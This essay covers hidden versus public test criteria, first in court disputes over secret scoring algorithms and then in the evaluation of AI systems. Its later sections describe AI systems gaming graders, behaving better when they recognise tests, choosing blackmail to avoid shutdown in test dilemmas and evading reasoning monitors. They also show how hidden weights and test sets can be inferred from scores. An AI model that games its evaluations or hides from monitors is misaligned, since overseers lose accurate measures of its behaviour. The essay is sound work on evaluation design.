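A woman in Austria, known in court as CK, was refused a €10-a-month mobile phone contract because an automated credit check had rated her a bad risk. The company that scored her, Dun & Bradstreet Austria, told her that it had given certain social and demographic data equal weight. The information it gave her suggested that she was creditworthy, but it refused to say more, claiming that its method was a trade secret.

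An expert appointed by an Austrian court thought CK should get the formula, the values the company had assigned to her, and a list of other scores from the six months on either side of hers. The Court of Justice of the European Union held instead, in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), that she had a right to an explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to her data, in terms she could understand. A complex formula wouldn't meet this requirement, because most people couldn't use it to work out why they had been refused. It might be enough to tell her how far different personal data would have changed the result.

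If a company thinks an explanation would reveal a trade secret, it has to show the information to a regulator or court, which weighs secrecy against the person's rights in that case and decides how much the person should get. The regulator or court can still keep the information secret, but the judges ruled out an Austrian provision that generally denied access whenever it would compromise a trade secret.

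The company was protecting its business, so the judges didn't consider gaming. The kind of explanation they described would probably make gaming somewhat easier. If CK learns that a different address would have got her the contract, her neighbour may apply from a cousin's flat. If enough people compared explanations, they could reconstruct much of the formula. An assessor who gives explanations should therefore expect to lose some secrecy each year.

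### Scores that nobody could check

The school district in Houston, Texas, judged teachers partly by how much their students' test results grew compared with the state average. A private company, SAS, calculated the scores with software it kept secret even from the district. From 2012 to 2014, student performance made up half of a teacher's appraisal. The district used these scores to define which teachers were ineffective, and it wanted to keep no more than 15 percent of them.

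The teachers' union and nine teachers sued. In *Houston Federation of Teachers, Local 2415 v. Houston Independent School District* (2017), the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Texas noted that the district didn't audit the scores and that it admitted teachers couldn't reproduce their own. The teachers' expert couldn't reproduce them either, despite having far more access to the code than any teacher. Even if someone found a mistake, the district wouldn't promptly correct it, because it would have had to pay for a new analysis of every teacher, which might have changed everyone else's score.

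The judge relied on an earlier case about two air traffic controllers, whose employer fired them for drug use after their urine samples had been destroyed. An appeals court had held that the controllers should have been able to test the samples for themselves. By the same reasoning, the judge allowed the teachers' claim of unfair procedure to go forward. If a secret algorithm doesn't allow a fair hearing, he wrote, the remedy is to "overturn the policy, while leaving the trade secrets intact".

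The case never went to trial. Loewus reported in *Houston District Settles Lawsuit With Teachers' Union Over Value-Added Scores* (2017) that the two sides settled that October. According to the teachers' union AFT, the district agreed not to use the scores to dismiss any teacher who couldn't independently test or challenge them.

The judge rejected the teachers' other claims. They had complained that the system was too vague to tell them how to improve, but he thought they had enough notice, because they knew they could lose their jobs over a low score and had a general description of the method. They had also argued that the scores were a bad measure of teaching, and he replied that the Constitution lets governments use blunt tools. So the teachers had a strong claim to check whether the company had calculated their scores correctly, but hardly any legal claim to a better measure.

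### Recent disputes in Spain and France

A Spanish program called BOSCO decides who gets a discount on their electricity bill. Civio, a transparency group, asked for the program's source code in 2018, after finding that BOSCO refused people who were entitled to the discount. Civio's *The Spanish National Court again rejects opening the source code* (2024) describes the security arguments that a court accepted against releasing it. The government had claimed that anyone who knew the code might attack its systems, use them to mine cryptocurrency or reach the tax agency's data.

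In September 2025 Spain's Supreme Court ordered the government to release the code. According to Civio's *This is the landmark ruling that sets a new standard* (2025), the court held that neither national security nor intellectual property automatically justifies secrecy. Vink's *Hidden automated decisions for social services* (2026) reports that by August 2026 Civio was preparing to use the judgment to request algorithms from the social security and employment services.

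BOSCO's code decides who is entitled to help, as a law does, so the case for hiding it is weaker than the case for hiding SyRI's, which chose whom to investigate. The French dispute is closer to SyRI because Cnaf, the national family benefits agency, scores households to help inspectors decide which ones to check. In response to Saintoul's parliamentary question *Contrôle des ayants droits de la CNAF* (2023), the government declined to list the variables, saying that ill-intentioned people could use them to get around the checks. CGT Finances, a trade union group, quotes a similar refusal on the grounds that fraudsters who knew the targeting factors could build false files around them.

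But the government's figures suggest that this reason applies to only a small part of the problem. Of the 740,000 checks that found overpayments in 2021, only 43,000, or about 6 percent, found fraud. Cnaf's *Note explicative datamining* says that nearly all checks are meant to find mistakes in people's declarations. Someone who doesn't know they have made a mistake can't plan to hide it, but might have avoided it if they had known which circumstances often lead to errors. These figures leave out undetected fraud, so the true share could be higher.

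In January 2026 the agency published the variables, weights and code of its new model for the first time. Cnaf's *Transparence et garanties éthiques autour de l'algorithme d'appui aux contrôles des CAF* (2026) explains that the model looks for households likely to have been overpaid by more than €600 in six months. The model uses facts such as income, benefits and whether a child over 19 lives at home, but leaves out nationality, gender and address.

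Most people can't easily change these facts to avoid a check, but at least one variable looks easier to manipulate. Income declarations now arrive already filled in, and claimants can correct them. According to the minutes in Cnaf's *Séance du comité d'éthique sur les usages des données* (2025), a household that lowers its income by €150 in at least two declarations is 2.9 times as likely to be in the target group. A dishonest claimant who knows this might lower the figure by €140 instead. An honest claimant whose employer reported too much income might be afraid to correct it, although the agency says most corrections are wrong.

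The agency can now check whether its old fear of gaming was justified. If people are gaming the new model, inspectors should find fewer large overpayments among the households the model selects, especially where the score depends on facts that are easy to change. The new declarations should also reduce overpayments by preventing honest mistakes, so the agency would have to allow for that effect.

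The dispute continued after the agency published its code. The digital rights group La Quadrature du Net and 14 other organisations had already asked France's highest administrative court to stop the scoring. La Quadrature du Net's *Mémoire en observations* (2026) says that the agency was still defending the secrecy of its current code five days after putting it online. The claimants argued that the published variables discriminate directly against protected groups. They still hadn't seen the variables in the previous model, which the agency was using when they brought the case. La Quadrature du Net welcomed the publication in *CNAF's discriminatory scoring algorithm* (2026) but said that "transparency alone is not enough".

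So publishing a test may not persuade people to accept it. The French claimants objected to the scoring both before and after they saw the formula, but once they had seen it, they could name the variables they objected to, and the agency could answer them.

A family also can't learn from a published formula alone whether it prompted an inspector's visit. In April 2026 the French rights ombudsman, the Défenseur des droits (2026), reported that some welfare bodies had told people late or incompletely about their use of algorithms. The agency stresses that an inspector always makes the final decision to check a household. The claimants reply that inspectors see the files in order of score, and cite committee minutes as evidence that inspectors check nearly all of the top 1 percent. The inspectors' role matters legally because the right CK relied on covers only decisions based solely on automated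 processing.

Random checks would avoid much of this dispute, since there would be no risk score to hide. According to Cnaf (2025), a working group of the agency's ethics committee thought a debate about random checks would be hard to avoid. But for each overpayment found, random checks would disturb more correctly paid households than checks based on a risk score. The housing office's assessor has less of this problem, because the assessor examines the same office whichever four indicators are drawn.

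### When openness distorts judgement

Openness can also make assessors worse at their work. The philosopher Onora O'Neill has argued that demands for audit and transparency can push professionals toward whatever is easy to measure and defend, without making them more trustworthy. C. Thi Nguyen, who calls transparency a form of surveillance, worries that experts who must justify themselves to the public will stop acting on reasons that only other experts can appreciate.

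Suppose an experienced inspector visits the housing office's tenants and notices that they glance at the manager before answering questions. She suspects they are afraid to complain. If she can report only what she could prove to a newspaper, she may leave this out and record that the tenants had no complaints. The published indicators would look better supported than they are.

This is a good reason to leave room for judgement, but a weak reason to hide the criteria. The inspector can say publicly that she looks for signs of fear, and privately explain what she saw to another experienced inspector. Her suspicion could also come from prejudice against the manager, and if she never has to explain it to anyone, nobody can correct her.

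Secret scores can distort judgement too. The Houston teachers alleged that the district made supervisors match their ratings of classroom teaching to the students' test scores. The district denied having such a policy, and the judge found enough evidence on both sides to leave the question open. If the teachers were right, supervisors replaced their own judgement with a number that nobody in the district could check.

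### What an independent reviewer can replace

A reviewer who can see the hidden criteria might protect people without helping anyone game the test. The European judges gave regulators and courts this role when a company claims a trade secret, and the lack of independent review counted against SyRI. An assessor who wants to hide indicators or weights would therefore have a stronger legal case if an independent reviewer had approved them beforehand.

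But even with a reviewer, CK had to get an explanation she could use. The Houston judge wanted teachers to be able to test their scores on their own behalf, so an audit commissioned by the district would probably not have been enough. An expert chosen by the teachers might have been enough, if given confidential access to the whole calculation.

The French agency's ethics committee examined the new model before anyone could read it online. Its members include academics, lawyers, agency staff and representatives of charities that work with claimants. In October 2025 they asked whether the model might discriminate indirectly against single parents, and whether some kinds of household would escape these checks altogether. They also pointed out that no algorithm can satisfy every standard of fairness at once, so somebody has to choose between them. The agency made that choice, though the committee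 could advise on it.

The committee also helped people outside it. The agency gave the committee a study of which groups were overrepresented among the highest scores, and did not mark it confidential. Some of the organisations suing the agency had seats on the committee, and the claimants submitted the study to the court. The agency now disputes that its own study is reliable. If the members had been sworn to secrecy, they might have noticed the same pattern but could only have asked the agency to act on it.

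The rulings come from different legal systems and rest on different rights, so no single court has endorsed everything that follows. Together, they suggest how much of each layer an authority has to disclose when a test can seriously harm someone.

| Layer | What the authority has to disclose |
|---|---|
| Criteria | The general standard, so that people know what can count against them |
| Indicators | Either the indicators themselves or enough other safeguards to make up for hiding them |
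| Weights | An explanation that the person can understand, and sometimes the full code if it decides who is entitled to something |
| Draw and timing | No advance notice of who will be checked or when |
| Results | The person's own result, with a real chance to find and challenge mistakes |

Drawing indicators at random from a published list and disclosing the results afterwards would fit comfortably within these limits. A permanently secret list would need an independent reviewer, and the assessor would still have to explain each serious decision to the person it affected.

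### From penalties to moral progress

These cases are about what authorities do to individuals. A housing office has no private life to protect, and if a poor score leads only to advice, its managers have a weak claim to know every detail of the test. But a manager who could lose her job over the score is in much the same position as a Houston teacher.

The tenants' position is more difficult because nobody is scoring them, so the right to an explanation that CK relied on wouldn't help them. But if the assessor wrongly announces that the office has improved, the money for repairs may go elsewhere. The Hague court's worry about hidden bias also applies to them, but their claim to see the test rests mostly on the moral arguments for public criteria rather than on these court rulings.

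The court also thought that people may be less willing to give the state personal data if they don't trust it to protect their privacy. Similarly, tenants who don't know what an assessor of moral progress is looking for may reasonably decide to say nothing in interviews, which provide some of the best evidence about the housing office.

Courts also ask whether a test is lawful, a much lower standard than whether it measures moral improvement. An assessor could explain every score, correct every error and give every manager a hearing, and still use a test that counts a form letter as a remedy.

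## Whether hidden criteria can stay hidden from a capable AI system

Suppose the housing office uses an AI system to handle complaints. The system reads tenants' complaints, orders repairs and drafts letters, and the assessor judges it on the same 20 indicators as before. In some ways this is easier than judging managers, because the system records everything it does and the assessor can send it thousands of invented complaints in an afternoon. But the system can also learn from the results of those tests.

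The assessor has to hide the indicators from the system's developer as well as from the system. In reinforcement learning, a common way to train AI systems, a grader scores a system's answers and training makes answers like the high-scoring ones more likely, so nobody has to tell the system what the grader rewards. If the developer knows the hidden indicators and trains the system on cases that resemble them, the system can learn to do well on the indicators without seeing them.

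Information about a hidden test can reach the system in at least four ways. The system may infer the indicators from the assessor's stated goal or from scores. Its training data may include descriptions of the test. It may also recognise that it is being tested, which removes much of the benefit of hiding the indicators even though it doesn't reveal them.

### Guessing the indicators from the goal

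If the criteria are public, hiding the list of indicators from a capable AI system achieves little. Large language models are trained on a huge amount of writing, including complaints, inspection reports and guides to good administration. Given the criterion of fairer treatment for people without political power, a capable model could probably name most of the ways to measure this at a housing office. Suppose it names 16 of the 20 indicators. In about 38 percent of years, those 16 will include all four drawn indicators, and in about 84 percent they will include at least three.

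This kind of guessing may do no harm. A system that treats tenants well in 16 ways because it expects the assessor to check for them is already doing most of what the assessor wants. The guessing becomes harmful if the system learns what pleases the grader instead. For example, a grader who reads hundreds of letters may give slightly higher marks to the ones that apologise, and training could then produce a system that writes good apologies but orders few repairs.

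Real systems show some evidence of this problem. Apollo Research tests AI systems for signs that they might work against their developers. *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes an earlier finding by Apollo and OpenAI that, as reinforcement learning progresses, models can increasingly favour the grader's preferences over users' instructions or the stated preferences of OpenAI's leadership. Publishing a criterion may therefore have little effect on a system if its training rewards something else.

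### What each score gives away

Suppose an assessor publishes the three indicators it uses and hides only their weights. After each test, the developer gets the three results and an exact overall score.

| Test | Complaints remedied | Decisions with reasons | Replies on time | Overall score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80 | 50 | 60 | 67 |
| 2 | 80 | 50 | 80 | 71 |
| 3 | 60 | 70 | 60 | 63 |

The first two tests differ only in replies on time. Twenty more points there raised the overall score by four, so the weight on replies is 4/20, or 0.2. Replies therefore contributed 12 points to the first and third scores. If a is the weight on remedies and b is the weight on reasons, the rest is

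80a + 50b = 55

60a + 70b = 51

and the only solution is a = 0.5 and b = 0.3. Three tests have revealed all three weights.

The tests have to be independent, meaning that no row of results can be produced by scaling and adding the others. If the second test had given 40, 25 and 30, half the first row, its score of 33.5 would have added no information. In general, working out 20 hidden weights takes 20 exact scores from independent tests. An office that gets one score a year would need 20 years, but a developer with an automated scoring service might need only an hour.

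Rounding slows this down. If the assessor rounds overall scores to whole numbers, the four-point difference between the first two tests could be anything from three to five before rounding, so the weight on replies could be anywhere from 0.15 to 0.25. More tests would narrow the range.

Pass/fail verdicts reveal some information about the hidden criteria, though much less than exact scores do. Suppose the assessor has secretly chosen four of the 20 indicators, uses the same four every time, and passes a system only if it meets all of them. There are 4,845 possible sets of four. Each verdict can at best halve the number of sets that remain possible, so 12 verdicts can distinguish at most 4,096 sets. A developer therefore needs at least 13 verdicts to be sure of finding the right one.

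The first verdict can nearly halve the possibilities. If the system deliberately neglects three indicators and passes, none of the three counts, which leaves 2,380 possibilities. If it fails, at least one of them counts, which leaves 2,465. A cruder method is to neglect one indicator at a time and see which omissions cause a failure. That takes at most 19 tests, since the developer can infer from the others whether the last one counts.

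None of this helps a developer predict a fresh draw, but fresh draws don't keep the list itself secret. If the assessor tried to keep the 20 indicators secret but published the four drawn each year, an observer would have seen roughly 13 of the 20 after five years and 18 after ten.

### Using the same questions again

The most valuable secret in an AI test is usually the set of cases, such as the invented complaints, because a developer who has them can train the system on them, but scores also reveal information about the cases.

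Suppose a private test has 1,000 yes-or-no questions, and a developer who can't see them submits 400 sets of answers chosen by coin tosses. Each set will get about half the questions right, with some scoring slightly higher or lower by luck. The developer reverses all the answers in every set that scored below half, and then answers each question by a majority vote of the 400 sets. The sets now average about 513 correct answers, and the vote combines these small advantages. It will score about 69 percent on this test, but about 50 percent on any new one.

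Honest developers try many versions of a system and keep those that score well, which can have a similar effect to submitting coin tosses. Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015), in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, warn that researchers who repeatedly adjust their methods in response to a reserved test set can easily end up fitting that set instead of the wider world. Their method for reusing a test set more safely compares a system's result on the reserved data with its result on the training data, and reveals the reserved result, with random noise added, only when the two clearly differ. It builds on *differential privacy*, a set of techniques for publishing answers that depend very little on any single record. *Preserving Statistical Validity in Adaptive Data Analysis* (2014) had already applied these techniques to the problem.

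Dwork and colleagues also show that limiting how much information the feedback contains can be enough. Suppose a developer learns only 13 pass/fail verdicts from a test of 1,000 randomly chosen cases. There are at most 8,192 possible sequences of verdicts, so the developer could end up with at most 8,192 different systems. The chance that a given system scores at least ten percentage points above its true success rate is at most about one in 490 million, so the chance that any of the 8,192 does is at most about one in 59,000.

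Thirteen verdicts could therefore be enough to expose a fixed choice of four indicators, but they barely weaken a test that uses a random sample of 1,000 hidden cases, so an assessor who wants a lasting secret should hide the cases. But after 29 verdicts, or three exact scores out of 1,000, the calculation no longer guarantees that the test is accurate, though it may still be.

### Learning the wrong rule

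People who know that a rule is hidden will try to work it out, and they may get it wrong. *Strategic Classification in the Dark* (Ghalme, Nair and colleagues, 2021) studies this with a mathematical model and experiments. It uses the example of credit scoring, where lenders usually don't reveal the rule and applicants try to learn and game it.

Suppose a lender wants borrowers whose true score is at least 60, and knows that anyone can add up to five points by tidying up their accounts. If the lender publishes a pass mark of 65, everyone with a true score of 60 or more can reach it and nobody else can. Now suppose the lender keeps the same pass mark secret. An applicant with a true score of 61 guesses that it is 63 and adds only two points, so the lender turns away a good borrower.

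Ghalme and colleagues call the difference in prediction error between the hidden and public versions of a rule the "price of opacity". They give a condition under which the hidden version always has the larger error, and recommend transparency in that case. Hiding a rule doesn't always make it less accurate, but the assessor can't assume that it helps.

An AI system with little feedback could make similar mistakes, such as concluding that the assessor rewards long letters when it actually rewards clear ones. More feedback would correct this but also reveal more of the rule. *Ambiguous Strategic Classification* (2026) examines partial disclosure, where the designer chooses both the rule and how much to reveal about it. Publishing 20 indicators and a rule for the draw is a simple example.

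### Why a random draw may not make a system more balanced

In the model by Ederer and colleagues, managers disliked risk, so a coin toss made them divide their effort between two tasks. A system trained to maximise its expected score is not risk-averse.

The reason is a basic fact about averages. If the results on the indicators are x₁, x₂ and so on, and the assessor draws the weights w₁, w₂ and so on independently of those results, then

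E[w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + …] = E[w₁]x₁ + E[w₂]x₂ + …

where E means the average over all possible draws. If the assessor draws four of 20 indicators and gives each a quarter of the score, every indicator has a one-in-five chance of a weight of 1/4, which makes its average weight 1/20. The system's best policy is the same as if the assessor had announced that all 20 would count for 1/20 each.

This matters when the system can't do everything. Suppose it has ten units of computing to use on a complaint, and each unit earns three points if used to give reasons or two if used to find a remedy. A coin toss decides which counts. If the system uses every unit on reasons, it gets 30 points or nothing, for an average of 15. An even split gets 15 points or 10, for an average of 12.5. A system trained on the average score will learn to ignore remedies, even though it gets nothing half the time.

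The assessor can fix this by changing the formula. If the score is the square root of the points on whichever task counts, each extra point is worth less than the one before, and the system does best by spending six units on reasons and four on remedies. This works equally well if the assessor skips the coin toss and always counts both tasks equally, so the balance comes from the formula, which the assessor can publish.

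Real training doesn't maximise anything perfectly, and random weights make the scores noisier, which can slow learning. So a system trained this way may treat random weights as if they were fixed at their average, but we can't rely on it to do so exactly. The calculation also assumes that the system can't tell which indicators will count in a given case. If it can, it will concentrate on those indicators.

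### Training on cases like the test

Descriptions of tests also end up in training data, because researchers publish what they did and developers later collect the publications along with other text from the internet. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) had to allow for this in *Teaching Claude Why*, a study at Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models. They wanted to study a set of fictional dilemmas that Anthropic had already described publicly, so they did most of their experiments on models whose initial training had finished before that description was published and couldn't have included it.

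Retrospective transparency therefore creates more work for an AI assessor than for the housing office. If the assessor publishes last year's 1,000 test cases, every future model can train on them, so the assessor has to write new ones.

Kutasov and colleagues also trained Claude Sonnet 4 on situations that closely resembled the test dilemmas, in which a model could pursue a goal by doing something unethical, such as blackmailing an engineer to avoid being shut down. They generated tens of thousands of these situations and trained the model on about 10,000 examples in which the AI didn't take the unethical option. This reduced misbehaviour on the test only from 22 to 15 percent. Examples that also discussed the ethics of the choice reduced it to about 3 percent, and a larger set of these reduced it to about 1 percent.

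Training on cases similar to the test almost solved the problem as the test measured it, but didn't reduce misbehaviour in separate automated audits of other situations. Kutasov and colleagues call this kind of training risky because it makes misalignment harder to detect without substantially reducing it. In the housing office's terms, the indicator improved but there was little sign of progress on the criterion.

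Another kind of training generalised better. The researchers wrote conversations in which a user faces an ethical dilemma and Claude gives thoughtful advice. These were quite different from the test, in which the AI itself faces the dilemma and has to act. Yet training on them improved the test result as much as training on the large set of cases similar to the test, with about one twenty-eighth as much text. The resulting model also did better in an audit.

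The evidence comes from a company studying its own models, and most of the experiments used older models. A model could also, in principle, do well on the audits and badly elsewhere. Still, the pattern suggests that a good result means more if the developer never trained on anything like the test, so an assessor needs to know what the developer trained on as well as how the system scored.

### When a system recognises the test

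*Evaluation awareness* is an AI system's recognition that it is being tested. It can let the system behave differently during tests, much as a published monitoring calendar let American cities and factories pollute less on monitored days, but the system infers when it is being tested instead of reading a schedule.

Suppose the housing office's system treats tenants badly in 10 percent of ordinary cases, but in only 1 percent of the cases it recognises as tests. If it recognises 60 percent of the tests, the assessor will measure a failure rate of 4.6 percent, less than half the real one. If a new version recognises 90 percent, the measured rate falls to 1.9 percent. The assessor might announce that the system had improved, although it would be treating tenants exactly as before.

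Drawing indicators at random doesn't help if a system can recognise a test, because it can then do well on all 20 indicators until the test is over.

Companies now report on this problem when they release models. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) uses the term "verbalized metagaming" for cases where a model's written reasoning discusses how it will be graded or rewarded. It also cautions that observing no failures doesn't establish that a model is reliable in every setting. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra two months later. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a review of that model's system card, reports that the newer model showed more signs of knowing it was being evaluated and, in some tests, was better at evading monitors that read its reasoning.

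These findings don't show that the model behaves badly when nobody is testing it, because a model can mention a test and then do what it would have done anyway. But Apollo Research says its work with OpenAI has shown that awareness of evaluation and oversight affects how models behave, so assessors can't assume that this awareness is harmless. Counting how often models mention tests is also an imperfect measure, because a model may recognise a test without saying so.

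Artificial tests can also make a system look worse than it is. Kutasov and colleagues think Claude treated their dilemmas as the opening of a dramatic story and behaved as AI characters usually do in such stories. Misbehaviour was significantly more common when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude. A model that does something terrible in an obviously fictional situation might not do it in a real one, though it would be unwise to count on that.

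The assessor could avoid the problem by judging real cases. At the end of the year, the assessor would draw four indicators and a random sample of the complaints the system had handled. There would be no separate test during the year for the system to recognise. If it treated every complaint as one that might count, it would have to handle them all properly.

This method has two drawbacks. Tenants' complaints contain private information, and some tenants may not want an assessor to read theirs. A sample of ordinary complaints is also unlikely to include the rare situations in which a system could do the most damage. Assessors don't want to wait for a real opportunity for blackmail to see how a system responds, so they still have to invent some cases and make them as realistic as they can.

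### Public values and private questions

AI developers have begun to combine public criteria with private tests. Anthropic publishes a constitution for Claude explaining how the model should behave and why, and OpenAI publishes a similar document called the Model Spec. Users can read these documents and object to them, but some of the questions used to test the models stay private.

Publishing the criteria doesn't seem to spoil the test. Kutasov and colleagues trained a model on documents about Claude's constitution and on fictional stories about AI systems that behave well. The model's blackmail rate on their test fell from 65 to 19 percent, although the documents and stories looked nothing like the test. But they warn that a model could memorise the constitution without absorbing its values. A private test should put the model in situations that the constitution doesn't describe, since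 a model that has only memorised it will do much worse there.

*Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) describes several ways to keep test questions private. MLCommons, an industry consortium, runs its AILuminate safety benchmark privately and keeps sets of prompts in reserve to replace the ones in use.

An evaluator normally has to send its questions to the developer's computers, where the developer could record them. *Secure computation* lets two parties run a calculation together without showing each other their inputs. In one trial with a confidential biosecurity benchmark, the secure part took just over a minute. Researchers at Google DeepMind wrote that under such an arrangement "Google cannot see the evaluator's test prompts". They expect this to matter most for cybersecurity tests and tests by government bodies.

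Secure computation stops a developer from training on the test questions, but the model still has to read them to answer, so it may recognise that it is being tested. Secure computation also hides the questions from the people the system affects, so they can't object to a bad one. Even the public criteria are only partly democratic, because the companies write their own.

### Evaluators inside the companies

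If the public can't see the tests, an independent group could examine them on its behalf. In October 2026 Anthropic began giving employee-like access to a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models. Anthropic explains in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it can't publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it would help malicious people and some is commercially sensitive. According to Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026), the team has six members, who can publish their conclusions, and Anthropic can't veto them. Anthropic can still require the team to remove certain sensitive information, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

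In *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published in November, OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations. METR will look for misaligned behaviour in the company's largest reinforcement learning run. Apollo Research will examine, among other things, whether training gave models a reason to subvert their safeguards and whether anyone could detect an attempt. Goodfire will analyse what happens inside the models, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers.

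Transluce's task is the most relevant to hidden tests. In *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, Transluce says it will review internal evaluations that the public can't see, to find out how well they capture deception, manipulation and *reward hacking*, in which an AI system games the measure used to train it. This is like letting an outsider check whether the housing office's indicators accurately show whether tenants get remedies.

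| | METR at Anthropic | Transluce at OpenAI | Apollo Research at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access | Employee-like | Selected models, evaluations and records, for six weeks | Access within an agreed scope for six staff, for four months |
| What the company can keep out of the report | Non-public information | Non-public information, and all results about models used only inside OpenAI | Confidential information, but not findings that are merely unfavourable |
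| What the evaluator can say about the gaps | Whether Anthropic made redactions and whether findings depended on them | Which requests for access OpenAI refused, and whether its restrictions affected the conclusions | How redactions affected the conclusions, and which statements by staff OpenAI declined to confirm |

Giving evaluators access inside the company addresses two weaknesses of private tests. Evaluators who can see the training data can check whether the developer trained a model on cases like those in the test, which outsiders who see only the final score can't do. Evaluators with inside access can also examine models before they are finished. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing only the final version is insufficient, partly because of evaluation awareness and partly because a model may do serious harm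 inside the company before its release.

The public still has to take a lot on trust, as METR's first report under the new terms shows. The report, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), covers how much AI was speeding up the company's research. METR could freely share its broadest conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said the redactions were meant to protect information that could help its competitors. METR listed the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss, so readers know roughly what is missing. But they can't judge the evidence for themselves, and METR says much of it had several plausible interpretations.

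*Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) was an earlier review with weaker terms. The reviewers worked only from a report that Anthropic had written, and the company could have vetoed the whole review. Anthropic redacted nothing, probably because the reviewers had seen much less that was worth hiding. Counting redactions is therefore a poor way to compare agreements, since evaluators with better access will have more that they can't publish.

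Critics doubt that the evaluators are independent enough. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) says plainly that it is not. METR itself has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works in a research centre that also hosts some of them. Gyges thinks the rules for accountants would probably disqualify METR from auditing Anthropic. Gyges also objects to a comparison by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, with the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks. Those supervisors have the authority of the state, whereas Anthropic could withdraw METR's access at any time.

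The point about authority seems right, and it also applies to OpenAI. Transluce's staff need OpenAI's approval before they can start, and OpenAI decides whether to grant any further access they request. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the agreements but says they fall short of the employee-level access that Sam Altman, the company's chief executive, had promised in September. Transluce agrees that its access isn't comparable to an employee's. The social ties are harder to assess. They could make evaluators lenient, but few people understand these systems well enough to evaluate them, and many of those people know one another. Transluce takes no payment from OpenAI for its pilot, which removes one source of pressure.

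Without such access, though, outsiders may have to trust the company completely. Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) reports that experts at Britain's AI Security Institute took six hours to find a general way around the safeguards on an OpenAI model. OpenAI said it had fixed the problem, but the institute couldn't properly test the final version before release, so the public had to rely on the company's claim.

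Two further steps would reduce the need for trust without exposing the tests while they are in use. Transluce will give its unredacted findings to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which can question OpenAI's executives. An evaluator could also seal the redacted evidence with the same kind of cryptographic commitment that an assessor can use for a draw. If the company agreed to release that evidence after, say, three years, when the commercial secrets had lost most of their value, anyone could then check that it was what the evaluator had relied on.
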